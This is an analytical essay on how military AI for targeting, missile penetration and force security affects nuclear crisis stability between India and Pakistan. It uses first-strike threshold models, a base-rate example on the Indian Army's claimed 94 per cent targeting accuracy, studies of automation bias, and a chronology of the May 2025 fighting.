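# Military AI, missile accuracy, penetration and force security: effects on strategic stability in South Asia

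## What accuracy, penetrability and security mean for rival nuclear states

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought a limited war the following year, came close to larger wars in 2001–2002, and exchanged missile strikes in May 2025. Both are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, as is China, India's other nuclear-armed rival. Military AI is software that learns from data or plans by itself, and that armed forces use to detect, identify, guide, predict or advise. It can help weapons find their targets or get past defences, and help protect forces and the people who command them. Strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether such improvements make a crisis between nuclear-armed states more or less likely to escalate, and the concepts they developed then still apply to AI.

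### Accuracy, penetrability and security

Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Engineers measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons fall. Choosing the right aim point is a separate task, called target identification, and against nuclear forces it is often harder than hitting that point. An accurate missile aimed at a road junction will not destroy a mobile launcher that left the junction two hours earlier.

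AI mainly affects target identification. Satellite and inertial navigation already give missiles most of their precision without machine learning, but they cannot sort out reports from many sensors. A drone camera, a radar satellite and a radio receiver may all detect something on the same stretch of road, at different times and with different errors. Fusion software aligns the reports by place and time, estimates which of them concern the same object, and scores how likely that object is to be a missile launcher rather than a fuel truck. A decision-support system merges sensor and intelligence data in this way, then proposes targets or actions to a human commander. The commander may approve a proposal too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

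Penetrability is the ability of a missile, aircraft or drone to get through the other side's defences. Route-planning software can divide a map into cells, score each cell for danger based on radar coverage and terrain, and search for the path with the lowest total score. If a new radar switches on, the software can search again. In the last seconds of flight, terminal guidance can compare images from a camera or radar in the nose with stored images of the target, so the weapon can stay on course even if the defender jams satellite navigation.

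Security means protecting forces and their command system against destruction, intrusion, theft, and accidental or unauthorised use. Survivability is the part of security that concerns withstanding an enemy attack. AI's role in security is mostly to detect anomalies. Software can learn the usual temperatures and voltages of a stored missile, or the usual traffic on a command network, and flag deviations. It will miss some real faults and raise some false alarms, and tuning it to miss fewer faults will produce more false alarms.

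It is hard to establish how much of this has reached nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find it clear that machine learning now contributes to many nuclear command systems. Because of secrecy, they can only assume that it is mainly used for predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that launch authority, targeting and advice in a crisis remain largely free of it.

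*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 essay collection on South Asia that Topychkanov edited, brought together eight specialists from the region and elsewhere. They agreed that using AI to improve early warning, surveillance and physical protection would make a state feel safer, but that the same advances by a rival would make it doubt that its own retaliatory weapons could survive. This was a prediction, as the contributors saw few military uses of AI in either India or Pakistan at the time. They did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war there in the foreseeable future.

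### What stability means

Strategic stability exists when rivals have little reason to strike first (crisis stability) or to race to build more weapons (arms-race stability). Under crisis instability, a state's fear that its rival will strike first gives it a reason to attack before the rival does.

A state that builds more missiles but hides them well may improve crisis stability while worsening an arms race. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike, using the American and Soviet forces of the day. They found that cutting the number of weapons did little by itself for stability and could even reduce it. The type of weapon and the way a state based it mattered more than the total.

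Mirza and Mujahid (2025) argue in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* that India leads a race in military AI and forces Pakistan to follow. They cite 140 AI-based surveillance systems along India's borders with Pakistan and China, a first batch of swarming drones that India received in 2023, and AI centres that Pakistan's air force and army opened in 2020 and 2022. These examples are decent evidence that both countries' armed forces are buying equipment and setting up offices, but much weaker evidence that AI has changed either side's nuclear plans.

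### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

When a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs, neither wants to shoot. But each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether this kind of fear could lead two rational players into war. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy.

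In a simple model, a state can strike first or wait. If it strikes first, it suffers a loss F, mostly the damage from whatever the rival can still fire back. If it waits and the rival strikes, it suffers a loss S. If neither side strikes, the loss is zero. Let q be the probability the state's leaders assign to the rival striking.

Waiting then has an expected cost of q × S, because the state pays S with probability q and nothing otherwise. Striking costs F for certain. So the state gains by striking first when q × S is greater than F, that is, when

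q > F/S.

With F = 80 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.8, so leaders would have to be more than 80% sure of an incoming attack before striking first made sense. Now suppose the state gets better at counterforce, which means attacking the other side's nuclear weapons, launchers and command posts rather than its cities. Fewer enemy weapons would survive to fire back, so F would fall to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. Striking first would then make sense after some warnings that leaders would previously have waited out, even though their intentions have not changed.

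Daniel Ellsberg, then also a RAND economist, worked out the threshold in a more general form in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called it the "critical risk" and defined it as the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck. If peace is valued at zero, this is F/S, where F is the loss from striking first and S is the loss from being struck. If F rises until it equals S, the threshold reaches 1, and a state would rather wait even when it is certain of attack.

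Schelling's full answer to the burglar puzzle is in the same book as his *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance* (1980). Each player has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason, through madness or a mistake. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. When the fixed chance is 0.2 on each side, restraint is worth 0.64 and attack only 0.4, so both hold back. At 0.8, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 0.5, above which war is certain. Below 0.5, the "he thinks that I think" reasoning adds nothing to the danger.

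Fear builds on itself once the players stop calculating and get nervous. If each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened, both probabilities keep rising. Schelling showed that a warning system can produce the same spiral among calm people. Any such system will sometimes miss a real bomber and sometimes mistake a seagull for one. A government that grows more worried about surprise will demand less evidence before it reacts, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its rival sees this and lowers its own standard of evidence in response.

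Using AI to improve early warning should usually help, but Schelling noted that some improvements in detection make matters worse. If the last bit of protection against surprise attack brings more additional false alarms under a new system than under the old one, both sides may end up with more false alarms than before.

### How each property moves the threshold

In this example, two states, A and B, both start with F = 80 and S = 100. The figures are invented and show only the direction of each effect.

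| Change | A's threshold | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| A gets better at finding and hitting B's launchers | 40/100 = 0.40 | 80/125 = 0.64 |
| A builds missile defences that stop 20 units of damage | 60/80 = 0.75 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| A does both | 20/80 = 0.25 | 80/125 = 0.64 |
| A only hides and hardens its own launchers | 80/90 = 0.89 | 95/100 = 0.95 |

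Better accuracy and target identification, when A uses them against B's nuclear forces, lower both thresholds. A would suffer less retaliation, so its F drops. B would lose more of its forces if it waited, so its S rises. This creates use-or-lose pressure on B to fire its weapons before A can destroy them. B also knows that A's threshold has fallen, so it may raise its estimate of q.

The same capability does far less harm to stability when A uses it against tanks or militant camps. But B cannot always tell which targets A has in mind, because a drone network that finds artillery can also find missile launchers.

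Missile defence reduces F and S by similar amounts, which lowers the ratio whenever F is smaller than S. The effect is mild in the third row of the table and severe in the fourth, where A's defences face only the few missiles that its first strike missed. Kent and Thaler (1990) reached a compatible result for the superpowers in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, finding that a nationwide missile defence on either side generally eroded first-strike stability.

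Penetrability can therefore either help or harm stability. If B's retaliatory missiles can get past A's defences, B cancels the 20 units that A had saved, and A's threshold rises back from 0.25 to 0.40, which is stabilising. But if A gives the same evasive guidance to the missiles it would use against B's launchers and radars, more of A's first strike arrives, and the result is the same as in the second row of the table.

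Security is the most benign of the three. When A's launchers become harder to destroy, more of them survive for a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after an attack. B then faces heavier retaliation and A loses less by waiting, so both states' thresholds for striking first rise. Fault and intrusion detection help by reducing the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, which is part of what the rival fears. Ellsberg set the condition that a protective measure should not add much to the state's ability to strike first. Submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles met this condition reasonably well.

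Ellsberg's example of a bad bargain was a plan to put fixed, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. They would have enlarged the American arsenal but added little to its ability to retaliate, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack. They would have been useful mainly for striking first. Ellsberg reckoned that they would have lowered the critical risk for both superpowers and given Moscow more reason to expect an attack.

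All of these numbers reflect what leaders believe. If a government believes that its AI can track the enemy's launchers, its F falls whether or not the tracking works. If the enemy believes it too, the enemy's S rises. A false rumour about AI surveillance could affect a crisis almost as much as a working system.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is probably the loss a state can suffer without a nuclear strike. Suppose a state is losing a conventional war and would lose W by waiting, even if no nuclear strike came. The threshold becomes (F − W)/(S − W). With F = 80, S = 100 and W = 40, it drops from 0.8 to about 0.67, with no change in anyone's nuclear weapons. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war among the shocks that could weaken deterrence, and W may well be the term that matters most for Pakistan, which faces a bigger neighbour.

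The model also allows only two choices, an all-out nuclear strike or nothing. Real governments can fire one weapon as a warning, or attack an air base with conventional missiles. Such limited attacks can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an effect on the other side that nobody foresaw. Both India and Pakistan field dual-capable missiles and aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. According to Kristensen and Korda, an attacker that destroys such weapons in a conventional war may be destroying part of a nuclear force, and a defender has no good way of knowing which kind of warhead an incoming missile or aircraft carries.

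Ellsberg's two-player framework also leaves out third parties. An essay from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, suggests that deterrence in South Asia now implicitly depends on the United States intervening. If both sides expect American intervention, they may take risks that would look foolish in a two-player model. Ellsberg described the framework as, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions".

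### India, Pakistan and China

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for SIPRI put India at about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026, Pakistan at about 170 and China at about 620. India's total grew slightly over the year and China's rose from about 600, while Pakistan's stayed level. The Pakistani figure is especially uncertain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan has never published the size of its arsenal, and they think it could reach about 200 warheads by the late 2020s.

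India spends about $81 billion a year on defence, compared with Pakistan's $9 billion, and its army is more than twice the size, but the gap is narrower on their shared border. After a deadly clash with Chinese troops in Ladakh in 2020, India turned part of its offensive force toward the Chinese frontier. It could now mass roughly 29 divisions against Pakistan, which has about 23 in place and could raise that to 27 by pulling troops from its Afghan border.

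The two nuclear doctrines reflect this imbalance. India's stated policy is no first use. It says it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and that the retaliation will be massive. Under its policy of full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan threatens nuclear use against a range of attacks, including conventional ones. The policy's best-known advocate is Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once headed the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons from day to day. He now advises the National Command Authority, the body under the prime minister that decides whether to use them. In May 2024 he said, and then repeated, that Pakistan does not have a no-first-use policy.

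Kristensen and colleagues trace the lower end of the spectrum to Pakistani fears of "cold start", an alleged Indian plan for fast, shallow conventional attacks that would stop short of provoking a nuclear reply. Kidwai described it as eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, crossing the border within two to four days. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range missile for low-yield nuclear use on the battlefield. At the upper end, Pakistani missiles reach 2,750 kilometres, far enough to cover all of India. Kidwai concluded that there was "no place for India's strategic weapons to hide", but this confuses reach with target identification. Pakistan would still need to know where to aim, and AI might help either side locate the other's weapons.

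In the model, India's no-first-use pledge should keep Pakistan's q low, since India would not launch a nuclear attack out of the blue. But this holds only if Pakistani planners believe the pledge, and a growing debate over India's commitment to it has made it harder to believe. Pakistan's policy deliberately raises India's q.

Because India and Pakistan are neighbours, a ballistic missile fired from one would reach its target in the other in about five to fifteen minutes, compared with about half an hour between Russia and the United States. Detecting the launch and reaching the leadership would take up much of that time. Schelling's seagull problem, in which a false alarm is mistaken for an attack, is worse here because a government with so little time can hardly wait to check the warning.

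China affects India's nuclear planning directly and Pakistan's indirectly. Over the past decade India has put more of its nuclear effort into longer-range weapons that seem meant for China, although the rivalry with Pakistan still shapes its planning heavily. Topychkanov reports that many Indian writers dislike the phrase "strategic stability in South Asia" because they think it suits Pakistan, whose doctrine centres on India, better than it suits India, which has to deter two rivals. A capability that India builds to survive a Chinese attack or get past Chinese defences also changes F and S for Pakistan, whose planners have to deal with it whatever its purpose.

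### The stability-instability paradox

According to the stability-instability paradox, a higher threshold may not be entirely good, because a stable nuclear balance makes smaller wars seem safer and so more likely. Michael Krepon, who worked on arms control in South Asia for decades, traced the idea's history in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010). In 1954 the British strategist B.H. Liddell Hart argued that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. The usual citation is a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, but Krepon found that Snyder had reported the argument as one often made in the literature and then added, "but one could argue precisely the opposite."

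Krepon broadly accepted that nuclear rivals avoid major war while feeling free to make trouble below that level, but he had doubts about the first part. The United States and the Soviet Union felt less safe as their competition sped up, and their worst crises mostly came in the first fifteen years of that competition. In an essay for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, Krepon wrote that there was already ample evidence that nuclear weapons would raise tension between India and Pakistan, but that no one could yet say with confidence that the two would avoid a major war or a nuclear exchange.

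The political scientist S. Paul Kapur raised a sharper objection in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005). He uses "strategic stability" narrowly, to mean a low chance that a conventional war turns nuclear, and asks who should benefit from it. During the Cold War it was the Soviet Union, which had the stronger army in Europe and could hope to seize territory without setting off a nuclear war. In South Asia the stronger side is India. If escalation were unlikely, Pakistan could not rely on the risk of nuclear war to deter India, so Pakistan should behave cautiously and India should hit back hard. Kapur found instead that Pakistani forces or their proxies had repeatedly crossed the de facto border, and that India had declined to strike back across it.

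Kapur argues that nuclear danger, rather than nuclear safety, allowed the violence. A small attack is unlikely to bring an immediate nuclear response, but a full-scale Indian reply might eventually lead to one, so India holds back. The danger also attracts foreign mediators, who may get Pakistan better terms than it could win alone. Kapur adds that this works only up to a point, since nobody would risk even a skirmish if it would go nuclear immediately. The logic is close to Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which the brink of war is a curved slope where either party may slip and drag the other down, rather than a cliff edge from which someone decides to jump.

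If Snyder's version of the paradox is right, making nuclear forces safer in South Asia invites more fighting at lower levels. If Kapur's is right, safer forces reduce such fighting by removing some of the protection that has made Pakistan willing to start it. Snyder's reading is still current in Pakistan. Asma Shakir Khawaja, in The Friday Times' *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia* (2026), treats the paradox as the link between Pakistan's doctrine and strategic stability. On this view, full-spectrum deterrence is meant to prevent the conventional war that a stable nuclear balance would otherwise make possible.

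Kapur's case has held up only in part. Half of it rested on Indian restraint, which did not last. Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot in February 2019, and Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases in May 2025. Perhaps Indian leaders now think nuclear escalation less likely than they did in 2005, in which case the stronger side is acting as Snyder's paradox predicts. Or they may rate the danger about the same but be more willing to accept it. Precise conventional weapons could support either attitude, because a strike that destroys only one hangar is easier to see as limited, at least for the side that launches it.

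## India's AI targeting system in the May 2025 fighting

India struck Pakistan in May 2025, in what it called Operation Sindoor, after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Most of what the public knows about AI in that fighting comes from a briefing Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni gave reporters in New Delhi on 6 October 2025. Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the operation, said AI had helped the army locate Pakistani guns and missile units with 94 per cent accuracy.

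### From a radio signal to a commander's decision

The army combined 23 software applications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. Sahni named two systems. The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) sorts intercepted radio and radar emissions. Trinetra connects to Project Sanjay, the army's battlefield surveillance network.

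The army trained its model on about 26 years of data that Indian agencies and armed services had collected. Sahni said in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) that the data covered the frequency and signature of the adversary's sensors, where they had moved and which units had them.

Sahni did not publish the system's design, but his description suggests how it would process a target. If a Pakistani radar switched on near the border, an Indian receiver would record its frequency and signal pattern. The software would look for the closest match in the archive, which would suggest the type of radar and the unit operating it. That unit's past movements would suggest where the radar and the guns near it are likely to be. Live feeds from drones, radars and satellites could confirm or correct that estimate, and the commander would see the result on one screen. Heat maps at the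 joint operational control centre help staff decide where to send scarce resources.

If the commander decides to fire, another application forecasts wind speed and direction up to 200 kilometres inside enemy territory. Gunners use the forecast to calculate the path of long-range shells and missiles, which improves accuracy. ECAS helps identify targets, and after the strike the applications help staff assess the damage.

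Sahni said that a human stayed in the loop throughout. He did not say how long commanders had to judge each proposal or how many they rejected. His examples were guns, missile units near the border and long-range artillery, and the reports of his briefing do not connect the system to the missile strikes on Pakistani air bases.

The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the army modified its electronic intelligence application "in record time" during the operation. The fighting lasted four days, so the version commanders relied on can hardly have had much testing.

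### What the 94 per cent covers

Sahni's fullest statement, as quoted by The Tribune and ThePrint, is about where a particular machine, such as a gun or missile unit, would be on the border. It does not cover the share of weapons that hit their targets or how often the software can distinguish one kind of vehicle from another. Rediff has him claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" for tracking sensors and their units, which is a somewhat different task. The accounts also differ on whether the weather forecasts ran 48 or 72 hours ahead, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

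Several things are missing from the claim:

- **The tolerance.** A prediction that is 50 metres out may be good enough for artillery. One that is five kilometres out only tells a drone where to look.
- **The denominator.** Sahni did not say how many predictions the army checked. A unit that kept its radios and radars off may never have entered the count.
- **The false alarms.** Software that proposes ten positions for every gun will often include the right one.
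- **The truth it was checked against.** Pakistan's army knows where its guns were. India had to rely largely on its own drones and satellites, which were also feeding the system.

The figure comes from the army that built the software, and no outside body has published a check of it. In *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (2025), Sanjeev Sareen, a business school professor, credits Indian AI with faster decisions, fewer casualties and the avoidance of uncontrolled escalation. But the paper relies heavily on Indian officials and newspapers, and includes no independent measurement of the targeting system.

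Even by the army's own standards, 94 per cent may be low. In Asianet Newsable's *Indian Army advances AI transformation for technological self-reliance*, an Indian major general said that AI for detecting deepfakes needs to be more than 99.5 per cent accurate. Missing a deepfake is usually less serious than mistaking a missile launcher for something else.

### Twenty launchers among a thousand vehicles

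Suppose the army uses a classifier to tell nuclear-capable launchers from ordinary military vehicles, a harder task than the one Sahni described. Its sensors detect 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them nuclear-capable launchers. The classifier correctly identifies 94 per cent of each kind.

| | Flagged as a launcher | Passed as ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-capable launchers | 18.8 | 1.2 | 20 |
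| Ordinary vehicles | 58.8 | 921.2 | 980 |
| Total | 77.6 | 922.4 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags about 78 vehicles, but only 19 are launchers, because ordinary vehicles are so common that a 6 per cent error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones. It also mistakes about one launcher for an ordinary vehicle. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the 20 launchers is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71 per cent.

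A program that labelled every vehicle ordinary would be right 98 per cent of the time but would find no launchers, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well a program identifies rare targets. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, the classifier would flag about 25 vehicles, of which 20 would be launchers.

The false alarms may lead Indian staff to conclude that Pakistan is preparing for nuclear use, because they see 78 apparent launchers on the move when only 20 are there. In Schelling's model, this would raise their estimate of q, the probability that the rival will strike, for no good reason. If India were hunting launchers, it would also waste weapons on trucks, and Pakistan might work out from the pattern of attacks what India was looking for. If India were trying to avoid launchers, the false alarms would be fairly harmless, since their main effect would be that the army left 59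 ordinary vehicles alone.

Failing to recognize a nuclear launcher is more dangerous because it could cause inadvertent escalation. If the commander mistakes the launcher for an ordinary artillery vehicle and orders a conventional strike, Pakistan would see India destroy part of its nuclear force. Pakistan could not tell that the strike was a mistake, and may feel pressure to use its remaining launchers before losing them.

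### Whether better identification makes escalation less likely

Both critics and defenders of these systems can use the example. If India struck 100 of the vehicles that the software classified as ordinary, it would hit 0.13 launchers on average, compared with two if it chose 100 of the original 1,000 vehicles at random. The software therefore cuts the expected number of launchers hit about fifteenfold, provided that commanders never strike a flagged vehicle. The real gain would be smaller, because human analysts without the software would also do much better than chance.

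Better identification can also spare civilians. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, accepts in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that military AI may help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, fewer civilian deaths would mean less public pressure to retaliate. I think this is the best argument for the technology, but it holds only if the army uses its map to decide where not to shoot.

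An essay in South Asian Voices, the Stimson Center's online magazine on the region, warns that software trained on historical records may propose outdated targets, even with live feeds to correct it. An archive that goes back 26 years will include records of many units that have since moved or changed equipment. Pakistan also now knows how India uses the archive, and could change its frequencies or have decoys transmit old signatures.

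The essay's other main concern is that rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures. If so, the classifier's errors would not be spread evenly across the 1,000 vehicles, and an average accuracy figure would not show this. The classifier might distinguish launchers from fuel trucks almost perfectly but still confuse them with rocket artillery, which is what an army under fire most wants to destroy.

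Speed also complicates the comparison, because an army that identifies targets faster will probably attack more of them. If the software made each strike fifteen times less likely to hit a launcher but allowed fifteen times as many strikes, the overall risk of hitting one would be about the same.

The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran gives some idea of how much AI could speed up military operations. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines computer vision with other intelligence data. It brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. According to the South Asian Voices essay, American forces struck 2,000 targets in the war's first four days, 45 times the pace of the campaign against the Islamic State, which took about six months to reach that number.

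Software cannot explain all of that. Iran has air bases, factories and missile sites that planners can study for years, while the Islamic State's fighters were often hidden among civilians. The number of available aircraft also matters. The error that drew most attention in the Iran war was an American strike on a school in Minab, which killed nearly 170 civilians and reportedly relied on outdated data. It is not clear whether AI was involved, but the strike shows that a military with far more satellites and analysts than India has can still attack a target based on old information.

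Shereshevsky and a fellow law scholar, Yuval Shany, see a danger even when every target is correct. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not require them to, and armies hold back partly because they can find only so many. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system might produce fifty a day. He says this is theory rather than a finding.

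A longer target list would matter in South Asia, where states show that their aims are limited partly by keeping the list short. India opened Operation Sindoor with strikes on nine sites that it described as militant infrastructure. A commander with several hundred more targets already identified would find it easier to continue the strikes.

AI may have shortened the time between detecting a gun and firing on it in May 2025, but it did not replace the political decision to fight. India's government waited two weeks after the Pahalgam killings before it struck, and by Sahni's account people approved the targets. This record does not support another South Asian Voices essay, which argues that AI-enabled systems almost entirely skip the steps of verifying an attack and deliberating about a response. The essay warns that one false positive could therefore set off retaliation at machine speed.

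But Indian commanders want to move faster. Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, then chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, said in June 2025 that the side that completes its decision cycle fastest will win future wars. In November 2026, General Raja Subramani, India's Chief of Defence Staff, similarly predicted "a decisive advantage" for any military that can harness AI and act on it quickly, according to Prokerala's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026). Faster identification could instead give leaders more time to think, but only if they choose to use the saved time that way.

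### Do officers trust the machine too much?

A second check can remove most false alarms. If staff check each of the 78 flagged vehicles with another sensor that is also right 94 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 21 flags remain and roughly 18 are real launchers. But it is hard to keep the errors independent when both judgements draw on the same archive, and the checker has to be willing to overrule the software.

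*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that investigators and scholars have implicated automation bias in incidents during the Iraq War in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output too readily. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the airliner down, killing everyone on board.

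*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct measurement in a military group. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, and the participant could change the answer.

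On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Confidence in their first answer, rather than distrust of the AI, may explain some of these cases.

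Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible if the description is true. An Indian officer who hears that a system is 94 per cent accurate is given a similar description, but would be wrong to assume that the figure holds for a rare type of launcher.

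An experiment also found that serving personnel were more inclined to distrust AI than defer to it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information about the target closed the gap. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise found in realistic simulations that people do not always take an AI tool's data into account.

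These results weaken the claim, which critics often treat as settled, that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds verifying each target from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. The South Asian Voices essay on targeting repeats reports of that figure. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about decisions within seconds was probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the problem lay in the rules of engagement, and better-trained operators would not have fixed it.

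There are still reasons to expect automation bias in India or Pakistan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Sending a drone back for another look during a battle takes a lot of effort. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in which people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust it. Sahni reported a 1,200 per cent increase in users of the army's digital systems, so a large share of them must be fairly new.

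West Point cadets study AI, and Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". None of these experiments involved Indian or Pakistani officers, or anyone under fire. I think blind obedience to the software is less likely than critics assume, but to my knowledge nobody has tested how tired staff respond after reviewing hundreds of proposals in one night.

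### What Pakistan and India are building now

Pakistan has disclosed much less. Its air force's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing works on automatic threat recognition, data fusion and electronic warfare. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise called Gold Eagle. Official statements described it as centred on AI-enabled and networked operations, but they do not show how well any of it worked.

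Sareen found no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in the May 2025 fighting, and notes that Pakistan relied heavily on Chinese and Turkish technology for surveillance and drones. Sahni said that China had given Pakistan overt and covert support. According to the South Asian Voices essay that discusses the air force's centre, there are research exchanges with China, but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. Pakistan's silence is weak evidence either way, since its army has good reason to say little if it expects India to study its habits.

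India's plans are more visible. After the conflict, the army adopted an AI roadmap, which Elets eGov reports is meant to embed analytics and automation across military systems by 2027. Sahni also promised that a military large language model, a text-generating system like those behind chatbots, would be fully functional about six months after his briefing, or around April 2026. There appears to be no public confirmation that it has entered service.

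At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the army exhibited a related system called EKAM, a cloud platform cut off from outside networks. It offers chat, translation, summaries and document search, according to Daily Excelsior's *Indian Army showcases Indigenous AI arsenal at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. These are mostly tools for staff work. In *Generative AI and Military Applications* (2025), Nestor Derrick D'Souza, an Indian colonel, judged that the resources needed to make such technology ready for battle "seem prohibitive" for India.

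The government has since turned to a private company. On 27 October 2026 the Indian AI developer Sarvam announced an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, the headquarters that coordinates the three services. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion between sensors and weapons among the main areas of work, with humans overseeing operational decisions. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) reports that the agreement runs for five years. It is a memorandum of understanding, so it shows what India intends to build, not what its forces can already do. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that in November the government was also considering asking the defence sector to prefer Indian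 models and avoid foreign ones.

All three services will have access to the same foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build specific applications. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) presents this as a way for one service's lessons to help the next. Sharing models could also spread mistakes. If the army's software mistakes a nuclear-capable launcher for rocket artillery, and the air force checks the target with software built on the same model, a matching result may add very little evidence that the identification is correct.

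## The strikes on Pakistani air bases in May 2025

The Indian army's AI targeting system worked on guns and missile units near the border, but the air force carried out the strikes that most worried foreign governments. On 10 May 2025, it fired missiles at air bases deep inside Pakistan. One of them, Nur Khan, is within two kilometres of the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations.

### From Pahalgam to the first air battle

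The crisis began on 22 April 2025 with the killings at Pahalgam, mostly of tourists. A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement, called the attack a false-flag operation and offered to join an investigation, which India refused. In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), a detailed early chronology, the University at Albany political scientist Christopher Clary notes that India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the group, but that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

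India then suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the region's rivers between the two countries since 1960. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war and respond with force "across the complete spectrum of national power". Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, read this as a thinly veiled nuclear threat.

India launched its opening strikes on nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May. Seven were in or near Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the army appears to have hit those with guided artillery and drones. The air force attacked the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur in Pakistan's Punjab heartland. *The four-day near-peer air war* (Layton 2025) lists SCALP and BrahMos cruise missiles and Hammer guided bombs among the weapons for these deeper strikes. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists.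 Pakistan first reported 31 civilian deaths and later 40. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan expected an attack and had been moving people out of likely targets.

Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that night, but the number is still disputed. Pakistan first claimed five, then six. Clary finds evidence for up to four. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified a Rafale and a Mirage 2000 among the wreckage. During the crisis India neither confirmed nor denied any losses, though it said all its pilots were safe. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticised this silence for letting one-sided accounts dominate.

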